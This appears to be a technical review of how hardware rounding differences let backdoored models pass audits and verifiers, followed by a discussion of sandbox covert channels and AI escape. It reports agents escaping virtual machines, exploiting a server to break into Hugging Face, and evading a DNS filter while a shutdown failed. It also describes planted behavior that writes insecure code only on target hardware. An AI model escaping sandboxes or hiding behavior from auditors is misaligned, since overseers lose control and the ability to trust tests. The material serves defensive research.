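| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
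| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, NVIDIA library's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, NVIDIA library's Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples.

The dimmed images were made to be borderline, so the result doesn't mean that verified networks often misclassify ordinary photographs. The incomplete verifier CROWN didn't make the mistake on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its overestimates were too large to prove such close cases. CROWN failed only when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's design and weights. It then certified a network as robust even though all five programs misclassified an image within the distance.

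That second case matters if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from somebody it doesn't trust. Jia and Rinard reject adding a small safety margin as a remedy, because the gap between the true distance and the claimed one may be much larger in some networks, and an attacker can choose the weights to enlarge it. An example of such a margin is proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999.

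One remedy they discuss is to restrict the numbers a network can use. If every exact result is a multiple of some step s, and the rounding error is always less than s/2, rounding the output to the nearest multiple of s recovers the exact result on any platform. At the time, few researchers had studied how to train such networks to be robust.

### Planted behavior that verifiers missed

Some verifiers track the rounding errors in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this makes them sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic, but that the networks people actually run are computed with rounding.

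Their proof relies on the order of additions. Suppose a program adds 1, 1 and 16,777,216 in single precision, where the next number above 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If it adds the ones first, it gets 16,777,218, which is exact. If it starts with the large number, rounding removes each 1 and the total stays at 16,777,216. Many verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each result and rounds them outwards. A verifier that adds the ones first never rounds, so both of its limits are 16,777,218. Its interval contains the exact answer but excludes 16,777,216, which a platform that starts with the large number would give.

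A verifier could account for every order of addition if it could find the orders that give the smallest and largest totals. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is computationally intractable in general. They also prove that adding the numbers in decreasing order of value, or of absolute value, does not always give the smallest total.

To test working verifiers, researchers planted hidden behavior in a network that classifies MNIST digits. One version misbehaved at a particular precision, and three others did so when the platform added certain numbers in particular orders. The altered networks normally classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly, but only 0.11 percent when the hidden behavior was active.

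They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They used three configurations of β-CROWN BaB, for a total of ten verifier setups. They also ran the order-dependent versions of the networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of 1 or 10.

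| What activates the planted behavior | Environments where it appeared (of 8) | Verifier configurations that missed it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A precision different from the verifier's | Tested separately | 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 5 | 0 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 | 6 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 | 10 |

MIPVerify, for example, calculates in double precision, and it certified 97 of the 100 images as robust for a network that gets almost every image wrong in single precision. Only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono caught the harder version, and Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught the easiest version because their own calculations happened to activate the planted behavior.

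The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure of the verifiers, because nobody can list every order that a complicated platform might use. That standard is fair for a proof, which is supposed to cover every possibility, but this version isn't evidence of a practical danger.

The planted parts were also "quite obvious to detect", in the words of Szász and colleagues, because they had very large weights and ignored the input image. The researchers' aim was theoretical. They suggest that an attacker could make the parts less conspicuous but report no test of this.

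They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the platform, for example that it always adds numbers in the same known order. The verifier could then follow that order and apply the platform's precision and rounding rules.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared ordinary networks with deliberately altered ones. The study used an existing certifier, a kind of incomplete verifier that needs only a short calculation for each image. Let m(x) be the *margin*, the score of the network's chosen class minus the score of a competing class. Let L be an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The certifier approves an image if

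m(x) > L × ε

for every competing class. It calculates with exact fractions, and its developers formally proved it correct, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| False certificates found, original weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False certificates found, altered weights | 24 | 204 | 370 |
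| Share of all certificates, altered weights | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

With the original weights, Murray found counterexamples only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. Murray then altered the weights so that the scores stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors became about a million times as large. The altered MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The certifier could not detect the change because it doesn't account for the network's rounding. The search for counterexamples wasn't exhaustive, so the true number of false certificates may be higher.

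Murray's own certifier requires the margin to exceed L × ε by enough to cover the effect of rounding on any image within the distance. It rejected every certificate that Murray had found to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. The stricter requirement also rejected few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behavior in double precision before deployment recovered most of them.

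A computer has checked the proofs behind the new method, but not the program that applies it. The theory covers fully connected networks whose arithmetic follows the floating-point standard. The special matrix units in GPUs mostly depart from that standard, so extending the theory to them would take more work.

Other researchers try to verify the program code itself, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), a study of automated tools for this, shows why the code matters with the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision. Earlier attempts to use such tools on neural networks had mixed results.

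### Why a model can behave differently on different chips

The rounding differences between platforms are small, but *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they are enough to identify the system running a known language model from the text of its answers. They seldom change any single decision in an ordinary model, because the top options rarely have nearly equal scores. Someone who controls the weights can create such a near-tie, or make the later layers amplify the differences, so that the platform affects the outcome. The altered model contains no instruction that checks which chip it is running on, so reading its code would not reveal that its behavior depends on the platform.

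### Image classifiers that disagree between GPUs

Möller and colleagues, whose matrix example showed an A100 and an H100 giving different sums, then built models that misbehave only on chosen hardware. They imagined a company that develops software on one type of GPU and runs it for customers on another. An attacker who supplies the model wants it to misclassify a chosen image only on the second type. If the company tests the image on its development machines, the model classifies it correctly.

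The study covered three image classifiers that use the ImageNet collection of photographs: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer. Möller and colleagues ran them on five NVIDIA setups: an H100, an A100, an A100 partitioned by software, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts with different images.

In single precision, the average success rate for each GPU across its pairings was between 94 and 100 percent, excluding one pair that failed completely. That pair, an ordinary A100 and a partitioned A100, computed bitwise identical results for ResNet, so no alteration could make their answers differ. Partitioning slightly changed the results for the vision transformer and EfficientNet, and the attack worked on the pair for those models. In the two 16-bit formats, the attack succeeded almost every time except on the pair with identical results.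 The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance.

Möller and colleagues also tried to make a model misclassify an image on one setup and classify it correctly on all the others. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts with ResNet and EfficientNet. With the vision transformer, it worked in 90 percent or more of attempts for the two A100 setups and 64 to 69 percent for the rest. A developer could therefore check such a model on several types of GPU and see nothing wrong.

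The method works only on a few images the attacker has chosen in advance. It worked more than half the time with up to four images in one model, but became ineffective with more. Each image needs its own change to the model, and these changes interfere with one another.

Möller and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement by running the first layers of an altered model on one GPU and the remaining layers on another, moving the switch point one layer at a time. In a vision transformer altered for the A100 and another GPU with different convolution kernels, they generally traced the disagreement to the first layer, as one would expect, since that layer is a convolution. In ResNet and EfficientNet, small differences built up over many layers until they changed the answer. The size of the differences mattered little, since the attack succeeded as often on pairs of GPUs where the vision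 transformer's first layer gave identical results and only later layers deviated slightly.

### A language model that writes vulnerable code on one chip

The classifier attack changes a single decision about an image known in advance. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes language models altered so that the platform could affect their answers to unseen prompts.

The researchers first measured how much the internal values of the model Qwen3-4B varied across 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, Apple computers and server processors from several companies. Of the 253 pairs of platforms, only two consistently gave indistinguishable values, one pair of Intel processors and one of AMD processors. None of these four processors supports BF16 directly, so their software uses 32-bit arithmetic instead, which produces smaller differences. Four Apple chips gave distinguishable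 values when the model ran on their built-in GPUs, but not when it ran on their main processors.

In a harmless demonstration, the altered model began each otherwise ordinary answer with an invisible character that a program could read to identify the platform.

| Platforms | Answers with the correct marker |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200, Alibaba Yitian-710 | 96% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA A100 | 99% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA H100 | 92% |
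| NVIDIA H200, Amazon Graviton, Google TPU | 98% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA A100, NVIDIA DGX Spark | 95% |

The H200 and H100, which belong to the same generation, were the hardest to tell apart. The altered models' average scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, two standard tests of knowledge and common sense, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

To demonstrate a harmful use, Loose and colleagues altered the larger Qwen3-8B to write insecure programs on the target GPU, an A100, and secure ones on an H200, which represented an auditor's machine. They tested it on Python tasks that other researchers had designed to be hard to complete securely, and used the code-analysis tool CodeQL to check each answer for vulnerabilities.

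| | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.8% |
| Altered model on the auditor's H200 | 15.7% (standard deviation 3.3 points) |
| Altered model on the target A100 | 49.0% (standard deviation 9.0 points) |

Loose and colleagues first strengthened the differences between platforms, then trained the model to write insecure code. The baseline is the model between these two steps. On the auditor's chip, the altered model's rate of vulnerable code was 3.9 points above the baseline, not much more than the variation between runs, so an auditor could easily overlook the change. On the target chip, vulnerable code was about three times as common as on the auditor's chip. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag changed by less than two points.

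The tool found no vulnerabilities in about half of the answers on the target chip, although Loose and colleagues say that the attack "reliably induces" them. They also fixed the batch size at one, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would still work on a busy server, where the batch size varies.

### What an attacker would need

In both attacks, the attacker must be able to change a model's weights before the victim uses it. An attacker might publish the model or tamper with a copy that other people download. Loose and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows which model the victim will use and has access to the victim's type of platform and at least one other type. Both attacks use ordinary chips, whereas BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes an attack that uses a malicious circuit hidden in the hardware.

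In all of these studies, researchers deliberately produced the behavior. None shows a model developing it unprompted during ordinary training.

Related attacks change a model's behavior when the user prepares it for deployment. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack triggered by compiling the model, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes one triggered by storing its weights with fewer digits.

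### Further training removes most classifier backdoors

The most effective defense that Möller and colleagues tested was a little more training on ordinary images. A single update on 256 images removed most of the backdoors.

| Defense | Backdoors still working, vision transformer | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Two training steps | 2.24% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
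| Three training steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Running a single-precision model partly in 16 bits | About 25% | About 10% | About 20% |

The backdoor depends on an almost exact tie between two classes, and even a small update to the weights probably changes the scores more than switching GPUs does. This defense takes little compute, but the user has to be able to change the weights and would need to repeat any earlier tests or proofs, since those apply to the old weights.

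Changing the number format when running the model helped less. The attack worked even on models that used single precision from the start. Higher precision makes accidental differences rarer, but an attacker can place an image so close to a tie between two classes that very small errors decide its class.

Changing the batch size gave unpredictable protection. Depending on the model, the GPUs and the batch size, the success rate stayed near 100 percent, dropped to about 50 or 20 percent, or fell almost to zero.

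Möller and colleagues also added random noise to the input. The backdoors survived changes of up to about a thousand units in the last stored digit, but larger changes quickly disabled them. For a single-precision number just below 1, a thousand units is about 0.00006, much less than the 1/255 (about 0.004) between neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Noise might therefore disable the backdoor without noticeably changing the image, though a user would have to check that it doesn't reduce accuracy.

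### Higher precision and pruning disable FloatDoor's signal

Loose and colleagues tested their defenses on the smaller model with the invisible markers, using the H200 and H100 GPUs. They counted how often both produced their assigned markers for the same prompt. *Pruning* means setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster.

| Defense | Both markers correct | Change in MMLU score | Change in HellaSwag score |
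|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | | |
| Single precision throughout | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pruning the smallest 10 percent of weights | 0% | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Pruning 10 percent with Wanda, which also considers the inputs each weight receives | 0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weak random noise in the weights | 65% (standard deviation 26 points) | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Moderate noise | 11% (standard deviation 16 points) | −0.4 | −0.3 |
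| Strong noise | 0% | −42.4 | −40.0 |

Single precision and light pruning eliminated the correct pairs of markers and barely lowered test scores. Single precision shrinks the rounding errors but uses more memory and time. Pruning keeps the number format but changes the weights, which alters the pattern of rounding errors that the model had learned to recognize.

Noise was less dependable, with effects that varied greatly between runs. In experiments by Loose and colleagues, moderate noise disabled most of the markers and lowered the score on either test by less than half a point. These results are more favorable than their conclusion that noise strong enough to break the signal also ruins the model.

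A result of 0 percent means that the model no longer distinguishes the two platforms correctly, but the planted behavior may remain. For example, the score would also be zero if the model gave the H200's marker on both GPUs. A code-writing model in that state might produce insecure programs on both platforms, or secure ones on both. The defense would still help an auditor, because a test on either platform would reveal behavior that occurs on both. Loose and colleagues did not try these defenses on the model that writes vulnerable code.

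### Attackers who expect the defenses

Neither study tested its defenses against an attacker who had prepared for them. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around their defenses by accounting for them when altering the model, and they leave this to future work. Möller and colleagues applied their defenses to finished backdoors, so their results don't show whether a prepared attacker could get around them.

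Running a model in single precision may not always prevent these attacks. It disabled a signal built on BF16 rounding errors in one study, but classifier backdoors built for single precision worked well in the other. An attacker who expected a language model to run in single precision might be able to use the smaller errors that remain. This would probably be harder, since the signal has to work for many different prompts instead of one chosen image, but neither study tests it.

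Making platforms produce bitwise identical results is a more basic defense, because an attacker cannot defeat it by choosing different weights. If two platforms compute the same bits for every input, no model can behave differently on them, which is why the attack failed on the two A100 setups with ResNet. Kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU come close to this for language models, though they run somewhat slower. Identical results would prevent a harmful behavior from depending on the platform, but would not remove it.

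Loose and colleagues argue that until such defenses become standard, getting models from trusted suppliers is the only viable safeguard that doesn't require extra time and memory. Their pruning results suggest a precaution that uses fewer resources, at least against an attacker who hasn't anticipated it.

### Checking which computation a server ran

An auditor may also want to check that a server is running the agreed model. The usual method is to recompute some of the server's outputs and accept small differences, since the two machines may round differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) warns that in BF16 the permitted differences are large enough to hide deliberate changes to the computation. Such changes would be difficult to make, because the server would have to work them out while a user waited for an answer. The paper still recommends at least single precision for these checks,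 which leaves less room to hide changes.

Cankaya's program predicts a GPU's exact bits, so comparing outputs needs no tolerance in the cases it covers. The rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software produced an output. Checking for an exact match would expose a server that had secretly changed the model or its software, but not a backdoor in weights that both sides had agreed on, because a server running those weights correctly would pass. The same kind of program could, however, let an auditor run a model with the arithmetic of a GPU the auditor doesn't have and look for behavior that appears only on that GPU.

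## Timing and other physical channels that a sandbox leaves open

A running program affects its hardware by occupying the processor, filling memory, drawing power and warming the chip. A *sandbox* is an environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or contact. Most sandboxes control official routes such as files and network connections, so other programs can still observe some of these physical effects.

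### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes two worries for a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may not work as advertised, in which case its wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. It may also pass the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

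A program can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that the program's owner can open. It can also use things that people don't usually think of as outputs. If the owner receives a bill for the program's use, the program can encode information in the amount. Many systems lock a file while a program has it open, so a program that may only read files can still signal by opening and closing one while its partner checks whether the file is free. A program can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, which another program can detect by measuring how fast its own work runs.

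The last of these is a noisy way to send a message. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get the message through reliably, however small the effect on the system, as long as it is not zero. Information theory gives the speed. If the receiver reads each binary signal correctly with probability ½ + d, where d is small and the errors are independent, the highest reliable rate is about

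2.9 × d² bits per signal.

A receiver that reads each signal correctly 51 percent of the time needs about 3,500 signals for each reliable bit. At a thousand signals per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 15 minutes to send.

Lampson's simplest rule for confinement forbids a program from calling any other program. This is sufficient but impractical. Even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information, and so can the automatic sharing of processor time. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, whose designers must list every possible channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

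### Side channels and covert channels

A *side channel* unintentionally leaks information through a physical effect such as timing, power use or radio emission. A *covert channel* is a mechanism not intended for communication that a program deliberately uses to communicate. A program's running time is a side channel if encryption takes longer with some keys than with others, and a covert channel if the program deliberately runs longer to signal a 1. Both are timing channels, which Shmatikov defines in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as channels that carry information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

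An observer can exploit a side channel without anyone's cooperation, but a covert channel needs a sender and a receiver who share some convention about what the signals mean. A confined AI system could therefore use a covert channel only if it shared such a convention with another party.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies Lampson's problem to language-model agents. An agent has to communicate to be useful, so it always needs some permitted outputs. A list of approved destinations controls where its messages go but not what information they carry. Even if the content is harmless, the timing, size, number or order of the messages can leak information.

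### Reinforcement learning agents that found cache-timing attacks

A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small memory that it can read faster than main memory. Programs often share a cache, and each one's activity affects which data stay there. A program can therefore time its own reads to learn something about which memory addresses another program has used. Many encryption programs look up table entries at positions that depend on the key, so these addresses can reveal the key.

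Human experts found most cache-timing attacks until *AutoCAT* (2022) introduced reinforcement learning to search for them. The aim was to help designers find weaknesses in their processors. Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025), in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, describe the setting as a guessing game. At the start of each round, the environment picks a secret address for a victim program to use. The agent, which is given no known attack to copy, can use the cache, let the victim run, or make a guess. It observes only whether its own reads were fast or slow. It receives a small penalty for every action and a large reward for a correct guess.

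Nakanishi and Akiyama ran AutoCAT on 17 simulated caches. For 16 of them, it learned a sequence of actions that identified the secret every time. Learning took an average of 1.3 million to 44 million actions, depending on the cache. Each training run produces only one attack, and repeated runs on the same cache found fundamentally different ones.

Between 16 and 43 percent of the agent's actions left the cache unchanged. Nakanishi and Akiyama penalized these actions, which shortened training by about 5 percent on average, although training on one cache took 57 percent longer. They could do this only in a simulator, where a program can inspect the cache directly. On a real processor, inspecting the cache might change its contents.

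*MACTA* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers and detectors against each other in a simulated environment. The attackers evaded an advanced detector they had not trained against at an average rate of up to 99 percent. According to Nakanishi and Akiyama, the attacks also work on real hardware. *μRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to transient execution vulnerabilities, flaws in which a processor does work in advance and discards it but leaves traces behind.

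Like Thompson's genetic algorithm, these agents found ways to use a physical effect through a very large number of scored trials. But Thompson didn't specify which effect to use, whereas the designers of the guessing game built it around cache timing and gave the agent a timer. A simulated cache also contains only the behavior that somebody programmed into it. The results are good evidence that a search can find ways to exploit a known kind of leak in an unfamiliar cache, but much weaker evidence that it would discover a new kind.

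### The argument from the evolved radio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses confinement, which he calls boxing, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarizes boxing as physical or informational containment that limits an AI system's sensors and actuators. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* mentions that Bostrom also alludes to Bird and Layzell's evolved radio. The radio story has become a standard warning about boxing.

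The argument is roughly that people who isolate a computer rely on a list of the ways it can sense or affect its surroundings, and that list may be incomplete. The list for Layzell's board included no radio, yet a simple search turned the copper tracks into an antenna. A highly capable AI system might likewise find a route missing from its builders' list, so unplugging the network cable doesn't guarantee that a computer is isolated.

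This point about lists seems right, and Lampson had reached much the same conclusion without the radio. The radio is weaker evidence about what a confined agent could do.

The radio only received signals. Layzell had wired the circuit's output to his measuring equipment, so the search did not have to find a way to send a signal out. An agent needs a transmitter to send data out of a sandbox, since a hidden receiver would give it at most a new source of information or instructions.

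The search also had constant feedback. Layzell's equipment needed about 8 milliseconds to score a circuit, so ten thousand trials would take less than two minutes. By contrast, a confined agent that varied its power use to signal a radio outside would get no feedback on whether the attempt worked, so it would have no way to improve on a failure.

For a program to communicate this way, something outside the sandbox has to pick up the signal, separate it from noise, decode it and act on it. A radio crackling in the next room does none of this. The search on Layzell's board could also rewire transistors, while a program on a finished processor can only control which instructions the processor runs.

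These objections are much weaker in two situations. If an outside effect raises an agent's reward during training, the reward provides the feedback, and training can reinforce the behavior without any understanding of why it works. And if two agents run on the same machine, each can receive the other's signals.

### Knowledge in place of trial and error

A capable agent can know from manuals and published research how caches work and which covert channels people have already built. It could use that knowledge to design a signal, so it may not need to search blindly for one. It doesn't strictly need feedback either, because a sender that knows how noisy a channel is can choose a code that is reliable enough.

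Some evidence supports this reply, mostly from software. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The model escaped three times. The first time, it used recently disclosed bugs in the host's operating system. After Dinaburg updated the machine, the model used disclosed bugs whose fixes had not yet reached users. After he updated it again, the model found new bugs. It worked by itself for hours, consulting source code and research papers.

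It also tested its approaches on the real machine and abandoned those that failed. Some attempts froze the host, and Dinaburg had to restart it by hand. An earlier system, AgentSCA, worked in a similar way on physical side channels. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a language model read descriptions of the hardware, wrote measurement scripts and improved them using statistical feedback. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody had yet systematically studied the use of language models for side-channel analysis.

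In both cases, the agent used what it knew to choose where to start and relied on feedback after that. This is still a big change from the radio, because an informed agent may need a few dozen trials where an evolutionary search needs thousands. Some trials remain necessary because manufacturers rarely document details such as a cache's rule for discarding data, so someone has to measure them. The agent also needs a receiver for its signal, which it can't get from reading a manual.

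### What agents had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an AI agent that, on its own initiative, left a sandbox through a hardware effect. The closest case is a set of tests in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026. Agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection or shared writable files, passed information to each other through the timing of a processor cache they shared.

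The agents built the channels because researchers had asked them to, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports. A Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), describes the tests in more detail. In most of them, the researchers either pointed the agents to a particular channel or supplied a way to encode the message. In another, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses, from which they built a channel and agreed on a code themselves. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, and some relied on shared software or storage instead of the cache.

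Security researchers had already moved data between virtual machines in this way. The tests show that current agents can do it too when they have a cooperative partner on the same machine. The message went from one of OpenAI's test environments to another, so the tests don't show that an agent could reach the outside world this way, or that it would try without being asked.

In known cases where agents crossed boundaries that nobody asked them to cross, they exploited flaws in software and networks. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems found previously unknown flaws in a server that was their only permitted connection to the network. They used the server as a shared message board, which Lampson would have called a storage channel, and later broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

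On September 20, a research model looking for information about a person contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, 机器之心 reports, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run went on for about two and a half hours. In the UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026, internet access was switched on when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project.

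An agent that can find a new bug in a server has little reason to use a slow channel through the cache. That could change as developers close the software routes.

### Separate hardware

The most direct defense against a channel through shared hardware is to stop sharing the hardware, but stronger isolation generally takes more resources. The speaker in a talk covered by The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* started from the fastest arrangement, in which the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host.

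| Where the agent's programs run | What they still share with others | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Operating system, processor, caches | Little loss of speed, but direct contact with the host's operating system |
| Container, which restricts what a process can see and use | Operating system, processor, caches | Some setup and restrictions on what programs can do |
| Virtual machine | Processor and often caches | Extra memory and computation for a second operating system |
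| Separate computer | Perhaps the power supply, network equipment and surrounding air | Hardware that stands idle when the agent doesn't need it |

Running the system on a separate computer removes the shared cache, and with it the channel in OpenAI's tests. Some physical connections remain, since a disturbance can travel through a building's wiring despite filters, as happened with a soldering iron in Layzell's laboratory. Such signals are probably much harder to use than a cache, and filtered power and metal shielding weaken them. The larger obstacle to using separate computers is cost, because data centers save money by running many tasks on each machine.

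### Coarser clocks and fixed delays

A program needs a way to measure time to use a timing channel. Suppose a read takes 100 nanoseconds longer when the data is no longer in the cache. A program whose clock ticks once every microsecond will usually miss the difference, since a slow read crosses a tick only about 10 percentage points more often than a fast one. Repeated measurements still reveal the difference, so a coarser clock slows the leak but doesn't stop it. A coarser clock also hinders legitimate work. For example, an agent that writes fast GPU programs needs to time them accurately.

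Steven Lipner considered a stricter version in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). Each program would see a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, so other programs could not affect the time it reads. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Lipner doubted this approach because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. He concluded that closing covert channels seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

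Lampson's remedy was *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what the outside world will observe. If a program takes between 1 and 10 seconds to answer, the sandbox can hold every answer until 10 seconds have passed, so the delay reveals nothing. If running times are spread evenly over that range, this raises the average wait from 5.5 to 10 seconds. Hiding a program's effect on the rest of the machine takes more effort, and Lampson suggested slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity.

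An easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How well this works depends on how much data must leak to cause harm. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. This limit protects the weights very well but does almost nothing to protect passwords or to stop short messages between agents trying to coordinate.

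### Limited outputs

Developers can also give an agent fewer ways to act on the world. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training after the incidents of 2026. The models now practice searching and browsing on stored copies of web pages, which limits what they can learn about live websites. The surrounding infrastructure still needs some outside connections so that staff can run and monitor experiments, and the sandbox has to keep agents away from those too.

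The extreme case is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as strictly safer than general AI systems but still not particularly safe, because the people who read the answers can be manipulated and may come to depend on them. An oracle also lacks most of what makes an agent useful, since a person has to carry out every step it recommends.

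## What the cases share and what they mean for testing across hardware

Developers isolate an AI system in case it misbehaves, and test it to find out whether it does. Strictly, a test result applies only to the platform the test ran on. How much this matters depends on how the hardware came to affect the system's behavior.

| Case | What did the searching or altering | Property involved | Present during scoring or testing? | Carried over to another platform? | How it came to light |
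|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator (Thompson) | Genetic algorithm | Analog behavior of one chip | Yes, in every score | Partly; it got worse in another region and on another chip | Thompson clamped cells and moved the circuits |
| Evolved radio (Bird and Layzell) | Evolutionary search | Radio waves from nearby PCs | Yes | No published test | An oscilloscope showed weak, unsteady signals |
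| Linear network for digits (Foerster) | Evolution strategies | Underflow to zero | Yes, in every score | No published test | Foerster planned it |
| Failed reinforcement-learning runs (Zhong and colleagues) | Gradient-based training | Different rounding in two programs | Yes, but averages hid its effect | The harm disappeared when both programs matched | Comparison with an exactly matched program |
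| GPU programs that cheat on tests (Lin and colleagues) | Language-model agents | Rounding and parallel streams, among others | Yes, and the test rewarded it | Probably, since many GPUs share these features | Automatic checks and a language-model judge |
| Claude's compiler fault (Anthropic) | Nothing; it was an accident | A faulty compiled operation on TPUs | Only in some configurations | No; ordinary processors gave correct results | Users complained and engineers traced the cause |
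| Image-classifier backdoors (Möller and colleagues) | Researchers acting as attackers | Rounding differences between GPUs | Not on the developer's GPU | No, by design | The researchers planted them |
| Language-model backdoor (Loose and colleagues) | Researchers acting as attackers | Rounding differences between platforms | Not on the auditor's GPU | Mostly not, by design | The researchers planted it |

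An optimizer can exploit the effect only if it is present while candidates are scored. But an attacker who wants to avoid detection needs the effect to be absent during the audit, so testing on the deployment hardware matters most for planted behavior.

### Needing an effect or being disturbed by it

The tone discriminator needed the analog behavior of its chip, and Murphy's digit classifier needed rounding errors. Ordinary language models don't need such errors, and the reinforcement-learning runs went better without the rounding differences.

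An experimenter can tell these situations apart by removing the effect and measuring again, as Murphy did when he replaced his network with one exact layer. If the score collapses, the system needed the effect, but if the score stays the same or rises, the effect was only a disturbance.

A system that depends on an effect usually fails visibly when somebody moves it to a platform without that effect. Disturbances are harder to notice because they make some answers worse and others better, so the average may hardly change.

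This experiment can miss a backdoor because the altered model relies on platform differences only for its hidden behavior. Single precision disabled the signal that Loose and colleagues had planted, but the model's test scores stayed the same. Someone who compared only those scores would not have learned that the model had contained a backdoor.

GPU programs that hide work from a timer depend on the timer, so the experimenter has to check them by changing the timer. Moving to another chip is the wrong check for these programs too.

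### Three standards of sameness

Möller and colleagues write a model's output as f(x; h), where x is the input and h is the hardware. On this view, a set of weights defines a family of very similar functions, potentially a different one for each platform. Anyone applying a test result from platform h₁ to platform h₂ has to decide how similar f(x; h₁) and f(x; h₂) must be.

| Standard | Requirement | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
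|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise identical results | Every stored digit matches | If it holds for all inputs, that no behavior depends on which platform runs the model | That the shared behavior is safe or correct |
| Closely matching output probabilities | The probabilities of the next token differ by no more than a set tolerance | That short answers to the tested prompts are about equally likely on both platforms | That near-ties have the same winner, or that untested prompts match |
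| Matching behavior on a set of tests | Scores agree within the margin of chance | That average performance on similar prompts is about the same | That neither platform has rare faults or faults on chosen inputs |

Testing two platforms on a thousand prompts can prove that their outputs are bitwise identical only for those prompts. Extending the claim to every input requires showing that both platforms do the same operations in the same order with the same rounding. Batch-invariant kernels keep these the same across batch sizes, but not necessarily across types of chip.

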